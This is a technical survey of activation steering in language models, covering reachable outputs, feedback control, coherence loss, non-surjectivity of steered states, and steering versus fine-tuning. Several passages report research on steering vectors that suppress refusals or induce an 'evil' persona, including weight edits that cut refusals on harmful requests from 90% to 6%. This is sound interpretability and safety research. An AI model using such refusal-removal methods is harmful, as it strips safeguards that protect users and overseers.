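We can also use this to find the budget needed to change a token. In the example with "So long and thanks for", the logit of "that" had to rise by 1.7 relative to the logit of "all". If g is the gradient of the difference between the two logits, an addition u changes the difference by g·u, which is at most ρ times the length of g. If g has length 0.5, no addition shorter than 3.4 can put "that" ahead of "all".

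An intervener can reach the whole ellipsoid only if they can choose any direction. Someone who varies only the strength of one steering vector reaches a line segment inside the ellipsoid. In the example, steering along (0.6, 0.8) reaches only the points on the segment between (−1.8, −0.08) and (1.8, 0.08). Most steering experiments vary strength along one direction at a time, so they measure segments like this one.

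### How far the linear approximation holds

In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026), Ostrow, Qian and colleagues computed Jacobians from the middle layer to the last layer of four open models, using prompts that included encyclopedia text, code, mathematics and news. They point out that each Jacobian is accurate only near the activation where it was computed, and that the average of many Jacobians can have very different singular values from the individual ones. The ellipsoid for one text may therefore be wrong for another. Similarly, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) finds a matrix that reproduces a model's output for a given input, but the match is exact only at that input.

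If the Jacobian changes smoothly, the approximation error is at most L|u|²/2 for some constant L. With L = 0.1 and ρ = 1, the error in the two-number example is at most 0.05. The second coordinate can then shift by at most 0.15, so 0.5 remains unreachable. With ρ = 2, the half-axis along the second coordinate and the error bound are both 0.2, so the ellipse gives little information about what is reachable in that direction.

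Skifstad and colleagues tested whether a layer's Jacobian stays similar from one text to another. For each layer of Gemma-2-2B, they computed Jacobians at 50 activations and compared the output directions that each Jacobian affected most. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity reached about 0.8 in early and late layers, even for unrelated prompts. It was lower in the middle layers, around 0.5 for prompts about a single topic. A few singular values were much larger than the rest, so the ellipsoid for a single layer is long in a few directions and much shorter in the rest.

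This is limited evidence of linearity. The score doesn't depend on the input side of the Jacobian, so two Jacobians could respond to entirely different additions and still score 1. It also doesn't depend on overall scale. The similarity is also lowest in the middle layers, close to where Raj found steering most effective in other models.

Skifstad and colleagues also prove a bound on how the approximation's errors build up from layer to layer. In ten runs on Gemma-2-2B, the actual deviation stayed within this bound at every layer. They had to estimate the bound's constants from a sample, so these runs don't guarantee that it holds for other texts.

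### Feedback from layer to layer

If the approximation is good enough, engineers can use standard control methods to choose the additions. In the earlier heated-room example, the temperature outside is 0 °C and the room loses 100 watts for each degree above that. If the target is 18 °C, a proportional controller that supplies 400 watts per degree of shortfall leaves the room at 14.4 °C, where the 3.6-degree shortfall produces 1,440 watts, matching the heat loss. An integral term keeps increasing the power while the shortfall lasts, which brings the room to 18 °C, though the temperature may overshoot before it settles. A derivative term reduces the overshoot by cutting power when the shortfall is shrinking fast.

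Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, apply feedback control to steering, treating layers as time steps. The error is the difference between the average activations on desired and undesired prompts. Ordinary steering adds a multiple of this error, so it is proportional control. Their method, PID steering, also adds a multiple of the summed errors from earlier layers (the integral term) and a multiple of the latest change in the error. They prove that the integral term can cancel only disturbances within the range of the layer's average Jacobian, so a disturbance in a direction where the ellipsoid is flat remains.

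PID steering computes its vectors in advance from averages, so it doesn't adjust to the current text, but the method of Skifstad and colleagues does. At each layer, it measures how far the current activation extends along the steering direction and scales the addition by the distance from a target value. If the target is 10, an activation at 7 gets three times the addition that an activation at 9 gets, and one already at 10 gets none. The addition also depends on a matrix, computed beforehand from the layers' Jacobians, that balances the remaining error against the size of the intervention. Because they reuse this matrix for every text, they need the Jacobians to be similar across texts.

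The table compares the two methods by the percentage of continuations that were toxic. Models continued 1,000 prompts from a toxicity benchmark under each method, and the test was repeated five times.

| Model | No steering | PID steering | Feedback on the current activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.16 | 0.86 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.14 | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.26 | 3.52 | 0.12 |

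In Nguyen and colleagues' own tests on Gemma, 0.51% of continuations were toxic with PID steering, somewhat fewer than the 0.68% with the best comparable method without the extra terms.

Feedback doesn't enlarge the reachable set for a single text, because recording the additions it makes and replaying them without feedback would give the same result. But it lets one rule bring many different texts to the same target, which matters for controllability. Steering with feedback can still make a model worse at other tasks. In Skifstad and colleagues' truthfulness test, feedback raised Qwen2.5-32B's share of truthful answers from 57% to 87%, but the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice knowledge test, fell from 83% to 75%.

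### Preference and utility as the strength grows

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) models steering along one direction at low strengths as adding a constant to a concept's log-odds for each unit of strength. The log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the concept's probability, so p follows an S-shaped curve as strength increases. If the log-odds start at −2 and each unit of strength adds 1, the probability rises from 12% to 50% at a strength of 2 and to 88% at a strength of 4.

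Xu and colleagues followed these curves to much greater strengths at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-IT and layer 14 of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. They used test questions on psychopathy and power-seeking and ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark. Each question has two matched answers, such as a positive and a negative review of the same restaurant. If P₊ and P₋ are the probabilities of the two answers, they define

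preference = ln(P₊/P₋)

utility = ln[(P₊ + P₋)/(1 − P₊ − P₋)].

Preference measures which way the model leans, and utility is meant to measure whether it still does the task. Suppose the positive review has a probability of 3% and the negative one 1%. Preference is then 1.1 and utility is −3.2. If steering changes the probabilities to 1.8% and 0.2%, preference doubles to 2.2 while utility falls to −3.9. (Whole reviews are far less probable than this in practice.)

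As the steering strength grew, preference first changed linearly, then went through a transitional region and flattened out. Utility was generally highest near zero strength, although a small addition sometimes raised it. It declined at greater strengths and eventually leveled off too. This flattening of preference limits what one steering vector can do. For example, if the log-odds of a behavior level off at 1, its probability can't exceed about 73% along that direction, however large the budget.

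The utility measure counts only the two prepared answers, so a well-written third review counts against the model just as gibberish does. Some of the measured decline could come from probability moving to other good answers.

### Why coherence breaks down

Xu and colleagues explain the curves by distance from typical activations. They assume that the activations from ordinary text lie on or near a low-dimensional surface, and that the later layers work less reliably as activations move away from it. A factor D(m) represents this reliability, where m is the steering strength. They model preference as

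(am + c)D(m) + b,

where a measures how well the steering vector lines up with the preference, and b and c are constants. Utility depends on m only through a similar factor, because they assume the steering vector has no direct effect on it.

For example, let a = 1, b = c = 0 and D(m) = 1/√(1 + m²/100). At strengths of 1, 10 and 50, preference is about 1, 7.1 and 9.8, and it never exceeds 10. This reproduces the linear, transitional and flat regions. If D fell faster, preference would peak and then decline.

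The fitted curves match the data closely, with R² above 0.95 in most settings. But the preference formula has nine adjustable constants, because D has separate constants for positive and negative strengths, and that is enough to fit many smooth curves. Xu and colleagues did not measure how far the steered activations were from typical ones, so the fit is better evidence for the shape of the curves than for the explanation. Whether any prompt could produce the same activation is a separate question from how far it is from typical ones, and *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) addresses it.

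Taimeskhanov and colleagues derive a similar breakdown without referring to distance. They study a simplified model that has learned its training data perfectly and in which each concept is a separate set of tokens. Each token's logit changes at its own constant rate as steering strength increases. Most tokens first become more probable and then less probable, until nearly all the probability is on the few tokens whose logits rise fastest.

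For example, the tokens "the", "good" and "great" might have logits of 3, 2 and 0, and a vector might raise those logits by 0, 1 and 2 per unit of strength.

| Strength | "the" | "good" | "great" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71% | 26% | 4% |
| 1.5 | 27% | 45% | 27% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 5% | 95% |

At a strength of 1.5, the model outputs positive words more often but can still output "the", while at 5 it outputs little except "great". Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions are unrealistic for ordinary language, but their tests on eleven language models support the predicted pattern.

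In a full transformer, normalization is another reason for the flat region. It limits how much each layer can add to the residual stream, so a long enough steering vector outweighs everything else there. The final normalization then removes the vector's length and keeps its direction, so the next-token probabilities depend almost entirely on that direction rather than on the text.

An intervener who can choose any vector can pick a final activation that ranks the desired token first and add a very long vector in that direction. If the final normalization only rescales activations and the output layer has no bias, this works after any text, for every token that the output layer can rank first. But a fixed vector of this kind makes greedy decoding repeat the same token forever. Changing the vector at every step could produce any sentence made of such tokens, but the intervener would then be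 choosing every token.

### Coherent outputs are a smaller set

For a given budget, the coherent reachable set contains the reachable outputs that pass some quality test. It is smaller than the full reachable set if any permitted addition produces nonsense. A bigger budget can't shrink either set, but it can lower the share of permitted strengths that give good results.

Fan and colleagues measured this share with 1.4 million responses from three models of about 2 to 3 billion parameters, covering 150 concepts and 50 prompts. A language model judged whether each response lacked the concept, included it in a coherent answer, or was incoherent. Success first rose and then fell as the strength of the addition increased. For some concepts, responses went from lacking the concept to being incoherent within a narrow range of strengths.

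Between 11% and 23% of responses succeeded, depending on the model and the type of vector. These averages include many vector strengths that were much too low or too high, so careful tuning would raise the success rate. Surface features such as emojis and capital letters were the hardest to produce. On Gemma-2-2B, difference-of-means vectors succeeded 12% of the time for surface features, 30% for features such as asking a clarifying question, and 27% for personas and topics.

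Raj set an explicit limit on how much an activation addition could lower scores on three general benchmarks. For each combination of four models, seven behaviors and two directions, Raj chose the strength that changed the behavior most within that limit. The chosen strength then had to change the behavior and stay within the limit on new questions.

| Permitted loss of accuracy | Cases with a usable strength, out of 56 | Cases that also passed on new questions |
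|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 24 | 9 |
| 3 percentage points | 55 | 40 |
| 5 percentage points | 56 | 43 |

Under the strictest limit, the best permitted choice in 32 cases was not to steer. Raj notes that this may partly reflect sampling uncertainty, since the selection rule rejects a steering strength unless the data rule out a loss above the limit.

Averaged across the chosen settings, steering raised the probability of the intended answer by 12 percentage points on new questions. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. This is consistent with the geometry, because a random vector in 4,096 dimensions typically has only about 1/64 of its length along any given direction.

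Adding more tests shrinks the coherent set further. With the settings chosen for a 3-point limit, accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell by an average of 10 points, although Raj used only 64 questions per model and most individual declines were within the margin of error. Free-form answers differed from the multiple-choice results. On a scale from 0 to 4, steering lowered sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user, from 2.3 to 1.4 or raised it to 2.8, as intended. But steering toward hallucination and steering away from it both raised the hallucination score slightly. Under some settings, Llama 3.1 kept generating text until it hit the length limit.

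### Which concepts respond to steering

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tried to predict whether a steering vector will work before anyone uses it. They tested six models on 38 multiple-choice datasets about personas, truthfulness and safety. They defined a vector's steerability as the slope of the line relating steering strength to the logit difference between the desired and undesired answers.

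The best predictor of steerability was a signal-to-noise ratio, which is the squared distance between the average activations for the two kinds of answer, divided by the total variance within the two groups. If the averages are 4 apart and each group has a variance of 8, the ratio is 4²/(8 + 8) = 1. If each group has a variance of 32, the ratio falls to 0.25. The ratio's correlation with steerability was 0.76 overall and between 0.69 and 0.82 in the individual models. It was still 0.74 after controlling for either the dataset or the layer.

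Part of this correlation could be due to the lengths of the steering vectors. The vectors weren't rescaled to a common length, so a longer vector tends to give a steeper slope, and its length also appears in the ratio. But a measure that ignores length and depends only on whether the individual pairs of examples differ in the same direction predicted steerability almost as well.

To find out why the ratio works, Bhattarai and Alhanai generated artificial activations with a known concept direction. The ratio correlated at 0.91 with how closely the difference-of-means vector matched the true direction. This suggests that steering often fails because noisy examples produce a vector that points the wrong way. The evidence from the real models is only correlational and covers one method of making vectors.

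Once steering has begun, Fan and colleagues predict its outcome from the activations at the first few generated tokens. For concepts not in its training data, their classifier had an average F1 score (where 1 is perfect) of about 0.7 across the three outcomes. The direction in which the activations shifted predicted the outcome better than the size of the shift did. When they used the classifier to choose which strengths to try first, they found a successful strength about 98% as often as an exhaustive search did, while generating about 11% as many tokens.

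A behavior with a low signal-to-noise ratio may still be reachable with a different vector. In Xu and colleagues' psychopathy test, Gemma-2-9B-IT gave the target answer 50% of the time without steering and 53% with a difference-of-means vector. Vectors trained directly for the task raised this to between 97% and 99%.

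## Whether a prompt can reproduce a steered state

A steering vector moves an activation to a new point. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu) proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, no prompt produces the same point in the unmodified model, so a user could not reach the steered state by typing. "Non-surjective" here means that the function from prompts to activations never outputs the steered ones. The theorems concern the model's state, meaning its activation at a given layer and token position, and not the text it writes.

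### Why an exact match has probability zero

There are countably many prompts, and only finitely many fit in a limited context window. Each prompt produces one activation at a given layer and position, so the states that prompts can reach are isolated points in a continuous space.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that, for almost all weights, different prompts also give different states. This holds even though some parts of a transformer map different vectors to the same output. Standard layer normalization, for instance, gives the same result for (1, 3) and (2, 4). But prompts supply only a finite selection of vectors, so two prompts would give the same state only by accident.

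To show how unlikely it is that two prompts produce the same final state, the proof treats the squared distance between their final states as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, meaning that near every point it equals its Taylor series. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. For example, b − a² is zero only along a curve in the plane, and a curve has no area.

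One setting of the weights that separates the two prompts is enough to rule out "zero everywhere". If their last tokens differ, switching off attention and the MLPs leaves two different embeddings. If they differ only at an earlier position, one attention head can copy information from the first mismatch to the last position. Training starts from weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution, so the chance of starting on the zero set is zero. A step of gradient descent can't map a region with volume into a set without any, so the chance of being on the zero set is still zero after any fixed number of steps.

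The word "invertible" in the paper's title applies only to states that come from real inputs. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) notes that a strictly invertible function must also be surjective, which language models are not.

Mishra and colleagues apply the same method to the distance between a steered state for one prompt and the natural state for another. Their first theorem covers random steering vectors, and a simpler argument gives most of the result. Adding v at a single layer changes the activation there from r to r + v. This equals another prompt's activation r′ only if v = r′ − r. There are finitely many such differences, so a vector drawn from a continuous distribution equals one of them with probability zero. This argument doesn't need injectivity. Injectivity matters more for the search described below, because it guarantees that at most one prompt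 fits a given state.

Difference-of-means vectors require more care because they are computed from averages of the model's own activations, which might give them some special relation to the prompt-reachable states. An average of analytic functions is also analytic, so it is again enough to find one setting of the weights where no prompt matches the steered state. The proof assumes that the example prompts vary in length and that, within each of the two sets, no position holds the same token in every prompt. The second assumption fails as written for chat models, because chat software puts the same marker tokens at the start of every prompt. This gap looks repairable, since tokens that both sets share tend to cancel when one average is subtracted from the other.

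Someone could also choose v to force a match at one position. Suppose a prompt's activations at two successive positions are (1, 0) and (0, 2), and another prompt's are (2, 1) and (3, 3). Adding v = (1, 1) to the first prompt's activations gives (2, 1), a match, at the first position, but (1, 3) instead of (3, 3) at the next. By the third theorem, a match at the next position has probability zero. The theorem also applies to trained vectors, because any vector that produces a match at a position must equal the difference between the two states there.

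### Attempts to invert steered activations

SIPIT, a search algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues, recovers a prompt from its activations at every position of one layer. It tries vocabulary tokens at the first position until one reproduces the observed activation, then keeps that token and moves to the next position. It can search one position at a time because later tokens don't affect activations at earlier positions. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens exactly, taking an average of 28 seconds per prompt.

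A comparison of the last-token states of 100,000 prompts in each of six models, about 5 billion pairs per model, found no two the same. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two states was 0.13 in the middle layer and 0.62 in the last.

Mishra and colleagues ran SIPIT on three chat models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, Qwen-2.5-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. They used two steering vectors, one that suppressed refusals and one that produced an "evil" persona, and tested each on ten prompts. SIPIT recovered the prompts from unsteered activations, but with steered activations it failed at the first token for every model and prompt. When they made it accept the nearest token at each position, it mostly reproduced the original prompt. Given this text, the models answered as they do without steering.

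The theorem predicts the failure at the first token, but this is a weak test. No tokens precede the first position, so it has only one natural state for each vocabulary token, and a shifted activation is very unlikely to match one. The search also covers only prompts of the same length as the original, so it would miss a prompt that produces the steered state by putting a long passage before the question.

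In another experiment, Mishra and colleagues tried longer prompts, placing between 1 and 64 example exchanges showing the steered behavior before the question. They measured the distance between the resulting natural activations and the steered ones at the positions of the question and the steered answer. In Llama, the distance was smallest with no examples and grew as they added more. Yet with 32 or 64 examples, Llama's behavior became more like its behavior under steering. In the other two models, the distance rose only slightly.

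This shows that adding examples doesn't bring the model closer to the steered state. It is less clear whether the content of the examples caused the growing distance, because the comparison was with no added text, and any long passage before a question changes the activations that follow. A comparison with equally long examples of an unrelated behavior would show how much of the increase comes from length alone.

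### How near a prompt can come

A countable set can come arbitrarily close to every point of a continuous space and still contain almost none of them. For example, a number drawn at random between 0 and 1 is almost surely not a fraction, but there is a fraction within a billionth of it. So the theorems would still hold even if every steered state had a prompt-reachable state very close to it with the same effect on the output. Mishra and colleagues leave such near matches to future work.

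Counting the possible prompts gives a partial answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁴⁷ ten-token prompts. The shifts of a 4,096-dimensional activation up to some length R fill a ball of radius R. A ball of half that radius has one part in 10¹²³³ of the volume, so the states that ten-token prompts produce can come within R/2 of at most one part in 10¹¹⁸⁶ of the larger ball. Coming that close to every point would require prompts of at least about 260 tokens.

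But a near match only has to be close in the directions that affect the output. If only 50 directions mattered, halving the radius would divide the volume by about 10¹⁵, and there would be far more ten-token prompts than needed. The Jacobians that Skifstad and colleagues computed suggest that some directions matter far more than others. Nobody has measured how many directions matter for a given behavior in a whole model, and even a small number wouldn't guarantee that prompts produce the right states.

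Because some directions affect the output more than others, plain distance is also a poor measure of how differently two states behave. In the earlier two-number example, an error of 5 along the second axis changes the output less than an error of 1 along the first. The distances in the experiment with example exchanges count all directions equally, so they can grow even as the output gets closer to the steered output.

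Near matches could be more common when steering stays within the curved region where natural activations lie, since the steered state should then be closer to natural ones. Ordinary steering moves in a straight line, which can lead out of that region. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) instead learns the region's shape from data and moves along it. This still doesn't produce an exact match, because the states that prompts can reach are isolated points within the region.

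The obstacle to an exact match is that text is discrete. By Jiang and Haghtalab's theorem on transformers with layer normalization and residual connections, someone who could choose any input vector at every position could reproduce the steered activations. A soft prompt does not allow this much control, because it leaves the question's embeddings unchanged.

### Rounded numbers

The measure argument treats weights as real numbers, but computers store them with limited precision. The weights a computer can store form a finite set, which has measure zero, so a theorem that holds for all weights outside some set of measure zero isn't guaranteed to apply to any stored model. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) raises a similar problem for training, since an update on a finite grid of values no longer satisfies the condition that keeps the probability of a collision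 at zero.

Rounding even guarantees that some prompts of more than about 4,200 tokens give the same activation at their last position. By the earlier count in bits, there are more such prompts than values that a vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers can take. At such lengths, counting also no longer rules out an exact match with a single steered state. Matching a whole steered answer is harder, because a prompt of 128,000 tokens carries about 2 million bits, enough to specify arbitrary activations at only about 30 positions.

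In practice, collisions are hard to find. Von Strauss compared prompts from a collection of 100,000 texts in Llama-3 and Qwen models. He found no collisions at the models' usual precision or after rounding the activations to 8 bits, but he found a few at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the weights instead of the activations and found no collisions even at 4 bits. Inverting steered activations also failed in a 4-bit version of Llama.

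Von Strauss shows that rounding can't merge any two states if it moves each state by less than m/2, where m is the smallest distance between any two of them. For activations with d numbers, a rounding step below m/√d is small enough. In Llama-3.1-8B, where d = 4,096 and the smallest measured distance at the middle layer is 0.13, this means a step below about 0.002. The guarantee covers only the prompts that someone has compared, which are a tiny share of all possible prompts.

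### The same words from different states

Two states can be far apart and still give the same output, as in the one-number toy model. Mishra and colleagues found the same thing in Llama-3.2-1B when they put a steered response into the prompt and told the model to copy it. The model reproduced the response word for word, but its activations at those positions still didn't match the steered ones. Copying is a trivial way to reach an output, since the user already has the text, but it refutes the stronger claim in one of the paper's captions that no real prompt exhibits the steered behavior.

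In preliminary searches for less trivial prompts, neither an automatic prompt optimizer nor trained prefixes of up to 15 vectors reproduced the steered response.

### Examples and steering as changes of belief

Some behaviors respond to examples and steering in such a similar way that one formula can describe both. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues treat a model as though it held a belief about which concept is active, such as a psychopathic persona. In Bayesian terms, examples in the prompt supply evidence for the concept, whereas steering changes its prior probability, the one it has before any evidence. The two effects add up in the log-odds:

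log-odds = b + am + γN^(1−α).

Here b is the starting value, m is the steering strength, N is the number of examples, and a and γ measure how strongly the steering and the examples act, respectively. The constant α makes each additional example count less than the one before.

Suppose b = −4, a = 1, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. Without steering, the persona reaches a probability of 50% after 16 examples, because √16 = 4. With a steering strength of 2, it takes four examples, and with a strength of −1, it takes 25. Changing the number of examples can therefore offset a change in steering strength, and near the 50% point a small change in either can shift the behavior a lot.

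Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's yes-or-no answers on five persona datasets, with up to 128 examples in the prompt. For steering strengths left out of the fit, its predictions correlated with the model's actual probabilities at 0.98 on average. The formula also predicts how many examples it takes for the persona to become more likely than not, and these predictions correlated with the observed numbers at 0.97.

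These are good fits for a formula with four constants, but they describe averages over many questions with two possible answers and hold only for moderate steering strengths. In another model, phi-4-mini-instruct, the steering vectors had no clear effect.

Mishra and colleagues object that examples and steering can't be equivalent if no set of examples reproduces a steered state. The objection holds for the whole state, but the formula predicts only the probability of an answer, and many states can give the same probability. For instance, if the probability depends only on the state's first coordinate, it is the same for (2, 0) and (2, 5). Both papers would be right if examples led to one of these states and steering led to the other.

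Bigelow and colleagues also suggest that examples in a prompt and steering move the activation in the same concept direction. The total distances that Mishra and colleagues report can't confirm or refute this, because two states can match along one direction and differ widely in thousands of others. Comparing the prompted and steered states along the steering vector alone would test the suggestion directly.

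### Vectors far larger than natural changes

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) tests whether successful steering recreates the state that a model reaches when it does the same task without steering. The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B to turn present-tense verbs into the past tense and Llama-3.1-8B to translate English words into Spanish. Each prompt contained ten examples and had two versions, one with correct answers and one with the answers shuffled among the examples to hide the task. The difference between the two versions' activations at the last token is the natural change that correct examples cause.

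They then tried to make the model do the task despite the shuffled examples. As a reference, they replaced the last token's activation with the one from the correct prompt at every remaining layer. This produced the right answer on all 64 test prompts for each model. The table shows the effects of other changes, made at only one layer. Each effect is the change in the log-probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one, as a percentage of the change the reference produced.

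| Change at one layer | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Activation from the correct prompt | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Steering vector, scaled to the natural change | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Steering vector at its effective length | 54% | 82% |

At the lengths where they took effect, the steering vectors were 77 times as long as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. The natural activation at that layer had almost no effect, so the vectors clearly didn't work by recreating it.

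The ratios of 77 and 26 may not be typical of steering. Shih and colleagues tested one task and one early layer per model, chosen because steering worked well there. The natural change at the last token is also small at that layer, perhaps because the model still holds most of the task information at other positions or assembles it later. The direction of the vector mattered in Llama, where other vectors of the same length did little. In Qwen, a steering vector for a different task reached 67%, slightly better than the vector for the tested task.

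In another experiment, a much more targeted edit did change a state that the model then used. Shih and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model to track a position through a series of moves and write down each intermediate position. They then edited part of the activation at one written position to represent a different position, without changing the text. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the new position 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. When they changed the next move, the answer usually changed to match. Inserting the activation from a real occurrence of the new position worked as well as the constructed edit.

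An edited activation can therefore play the same role in later computation as one that text produces, even if no prompt produces the full state. For other steering vectors, including those in the translation test, similar behavior alone doesn't show this.

### From steerable to promptable

A steering vector that produces a behavior doesn't show that a prompt can produce it too. Finding the vector doesn't provide a prompt, and almost surely no prompt can reach the state the vector creates. Mishra and colleagues report that a text attack failed on one model but steering worked, although other text attacks might work. A tester who finds that steering works still has to search for a prompt separately.

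The fact that steering can produce a behavior also doesn't mean that prompts can't. In the persona tests of Bigelow and colleagues, prompts with enough examples produced the same answers as steering. To show that no prompt can produce a behavior, we would have to rule out prompts reaching any state that leads to it. The theorems rule this out only for the exact states that steering creates.

Under the belief formula, whether a prompt can reproduce a steered state could vary by behavior. With b = −4 and γ = 1, reaching a probability of 50% takes 16 examples if α is 0.5 but about a million if α is 0.9. A million examples would not fit in most context windows, while a steering strength of 4 would have the same effect in both cases. Even when the examples don't fit, a different kind of prompt might produce the behavior in a single sentence.

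## What weight changes can reach

Xu and colleagues use one formula for steering, LoRA and fine-tuning. An intervention shifts the output of a linear step by ΔWh + Δb, where h is the incoming activation and ΔW and Δb are the changes to the weight matrix and the bias. A steering vector adds only the constant Δb, while changing the weight matrix adds ΔWh, which depends on the text.

### Shifts that depend on the input

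Suppose two texts give the activations h₁ = (1, 0) and h₂ = (0, 1), and someone wants to raise an output number by 1 for the first text and lower it by 1 for the second. A constant Δb moves both outputs by the same amount, so this requires a change that depends on h, such as a rank-one ΔW that adds the dot product of h with (1, −1) to the output number. That dot product is 1 for h₁ and −1 for h₂. It is 3 for the activation (4, 1) and 0 for (1, 1), so the update's effect on a new text depends on that text's activation.

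A weight change ΔW also can't fully reproduce a constant vector, because doubling h doubles ΔWh. Many current models have no bias terms, and Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* that the weights of such a model can't absorb a fixed steering vector. The weights can, however, absorb projection steering, which removes the part of an activation along a unit vector d. To do this, one replaces every matrix W that writes to the residual stream with W − ddᵀW. If d is (0, 1) and a matrix would have added (3, 2) to the stream, the edited matrix adds (3, 0).

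Glass and colleagues used this kind of edit to suppress refusals in five chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The average refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 90% to 6%. They then fine-tuned the models on general instruction data, about 0.1% of which consisted of refusals, and the rate rose to 61%. Yet across all their experiments, fine-tuning restored on average only 0.4% of what the edits had removed from the weights. Very different weight changes can therefore lead to the same behavior, and the distance between two models' weights is a poor measure of how differently they behave.

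### How far steering can imitate fine-tuning

Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, compare small steering additions with small weight changes in the gated MLP that most current models use. This MLP outputs W_d m, where

m = φ(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h).

Here φ is a simple nonlinear function and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Adding Δh before the MLP changes the two products inside m by W_gΔh and W_uΔh. Fine-tuning changes them by (ΔW_g)h and (ΔW_u)h, and it also adds (ΔW_d)m to the output. If we ignore products of small changes, the two formulas otherwise match.

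Steering before the MLP has no counterpart to the term (ΔW_d)m. For example, if W_d writes only to the first coordinate of the MLP's output, changing W_d can move the second coordinate but changing h cannot. If the MLP's Jacobian is invertible, some small Δh can imitate the extra term for any one activation. But the required Δh generally differs between activations, and it may need to be larger in directions where the ellipsoid of reachable shifts is thin.

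Steering after the MLP avoids this problem because it adds directly to the MLP's output. Adila and colleagues steer later, after that output has joined the residual stream, because the MLP supplied only 40% to 70% of the magnitude at that point in a small Llama model.

Even there, steering and fine-tuning can express different functions. The paper's example is a block that outputs x + ReLU(x), where ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. The block maps 1 to 2, and −1 to −1. Fine-tuning the MLP's last matrix changes the output to x + αReLU(x), while linear steering changes it to β(x + ReLU(x)).

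| Desired outputs for x = 1 and x = −1 | Fine-tuning, x + αReLU(x) | Steering, β(x + ReLU(x)) | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and −1 | α = 2 | Impossible | α = 2, β = 1 |
| 4 and −2 | Impossible | β = 2 | α = 1, β = 2 |
| 3 and −3 | Impossible | Impossible | α = 0, β = 3 |

The limit on fine-tuning holds only because the example allows changes to a single matrix. Fine-tuning the whole model can also change the weights that produce x.

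The steering in their experiments is much more flexible than a fixed vector. At every layer it replaces the activation h with h + BAh, where A and B are trained matrices. A reduces h to a few numbers, and B expands them back to the size of h. BAh has the same form as a LoRA term, but it acts on the residual stream. A variant with a nonlinear function between A and B did only slightly better. For comparison, they trained one fixed vector per layer. The table shows the average difference from full fine-tuning on six benchmarks, in percentage points.

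| Model | LoRA | Adapter of rank 8 | Adapter of rank 1 | One fixed vector per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −2.2 | −0.2 | −2.8 | −2.6 |
| Gemma-3-1B | −1.7 | −0.7 | −1.5 | −4.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.8 | −0.9 | −2.4 | −3.4 |

The rank-8 adapter came within 0.2 to 0.9 points of full fine-tuning while training 0.04% of the model's parameters, about a tenth as many as LoRA. The last two columns come closest to isolating the effect of input-dependence, because those methods train similar numbers of parameters (0.005% and 0.003%). Input-dependence helped on Gemma and Qwen but made little difference on Llama.

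A steered model can be about as accurate as the fine-tuned model and still answer many questions differently. Two models that each answer 80% of questions correctly can disagree on up to 40% of them. Adila and colleagues also acknowledge that their theory is local and may fail for large changes.

### Turning a weight change into a steering vector

*First-Order Steering* (Kunda, Kurz and colleagues, 2026) derives a steering vector from a trained LoRA update. The method multiplies the update by a strength s and calculates how fast a layer's activation changes as s rises from zero. This rate of change is the steering vector, and s times the vector approximates the effect of the LoRA.

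The approximation has two sources of error. The activation may follow a curve as s grows, which adds an error of at most s² times a constant that depends on the second derivatives. The direction also differs from prompt to prompt, so Kunda and colleagues average it over many prompts. Averaging can cancel the effect entirely. In the example with h₁ and h₂, the rank-one update shifts one output by 1 and the other by −1, so the average shift is zero.

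The method was tested on three models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters, using LoRAs for three styles: elaborate analogies, bullet points and archaic language. Each test asked for one, two or all three styles. With steering at one layer, the outputs showed a requested style 46.4% of the time, compared with 30.3% for the best of five other steering methods. Most of that lead came from one model, and on Gemma it was only 0.7 points. Applying the weight changes themselves gave 79.9%. The gap between weight changes and steering was widest for analogies, at 74.8% versus 19.8%. These figures don't show how much the approximation itself loses, because the weight changes acted on every layer and the steering vectors on only one.

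### New directions in one attention layer

The output of attention is a weighted average of value vectors, so it lies in the space they span. *ReasonCACHE* (Gupta, Isola and colleagues, 2026) counts how many independent directions LoRA and prefix tuning can add to this space in one layer with a fixed context.

Let t be the context rank, the number of linearly independent vectors among the layer's inputs. A rank-r update ΔW to the value matrix changes each input x's value vector by xΔW. The inputs span t directions and ΔW has rank r, so LoRA adds at most min(t, r) new directions. A prefix of m vectors adds at most m, regardless of the context. Neither method can add more directions than the original value vectors leave unspanned. Within these limits, each method can add any directions.

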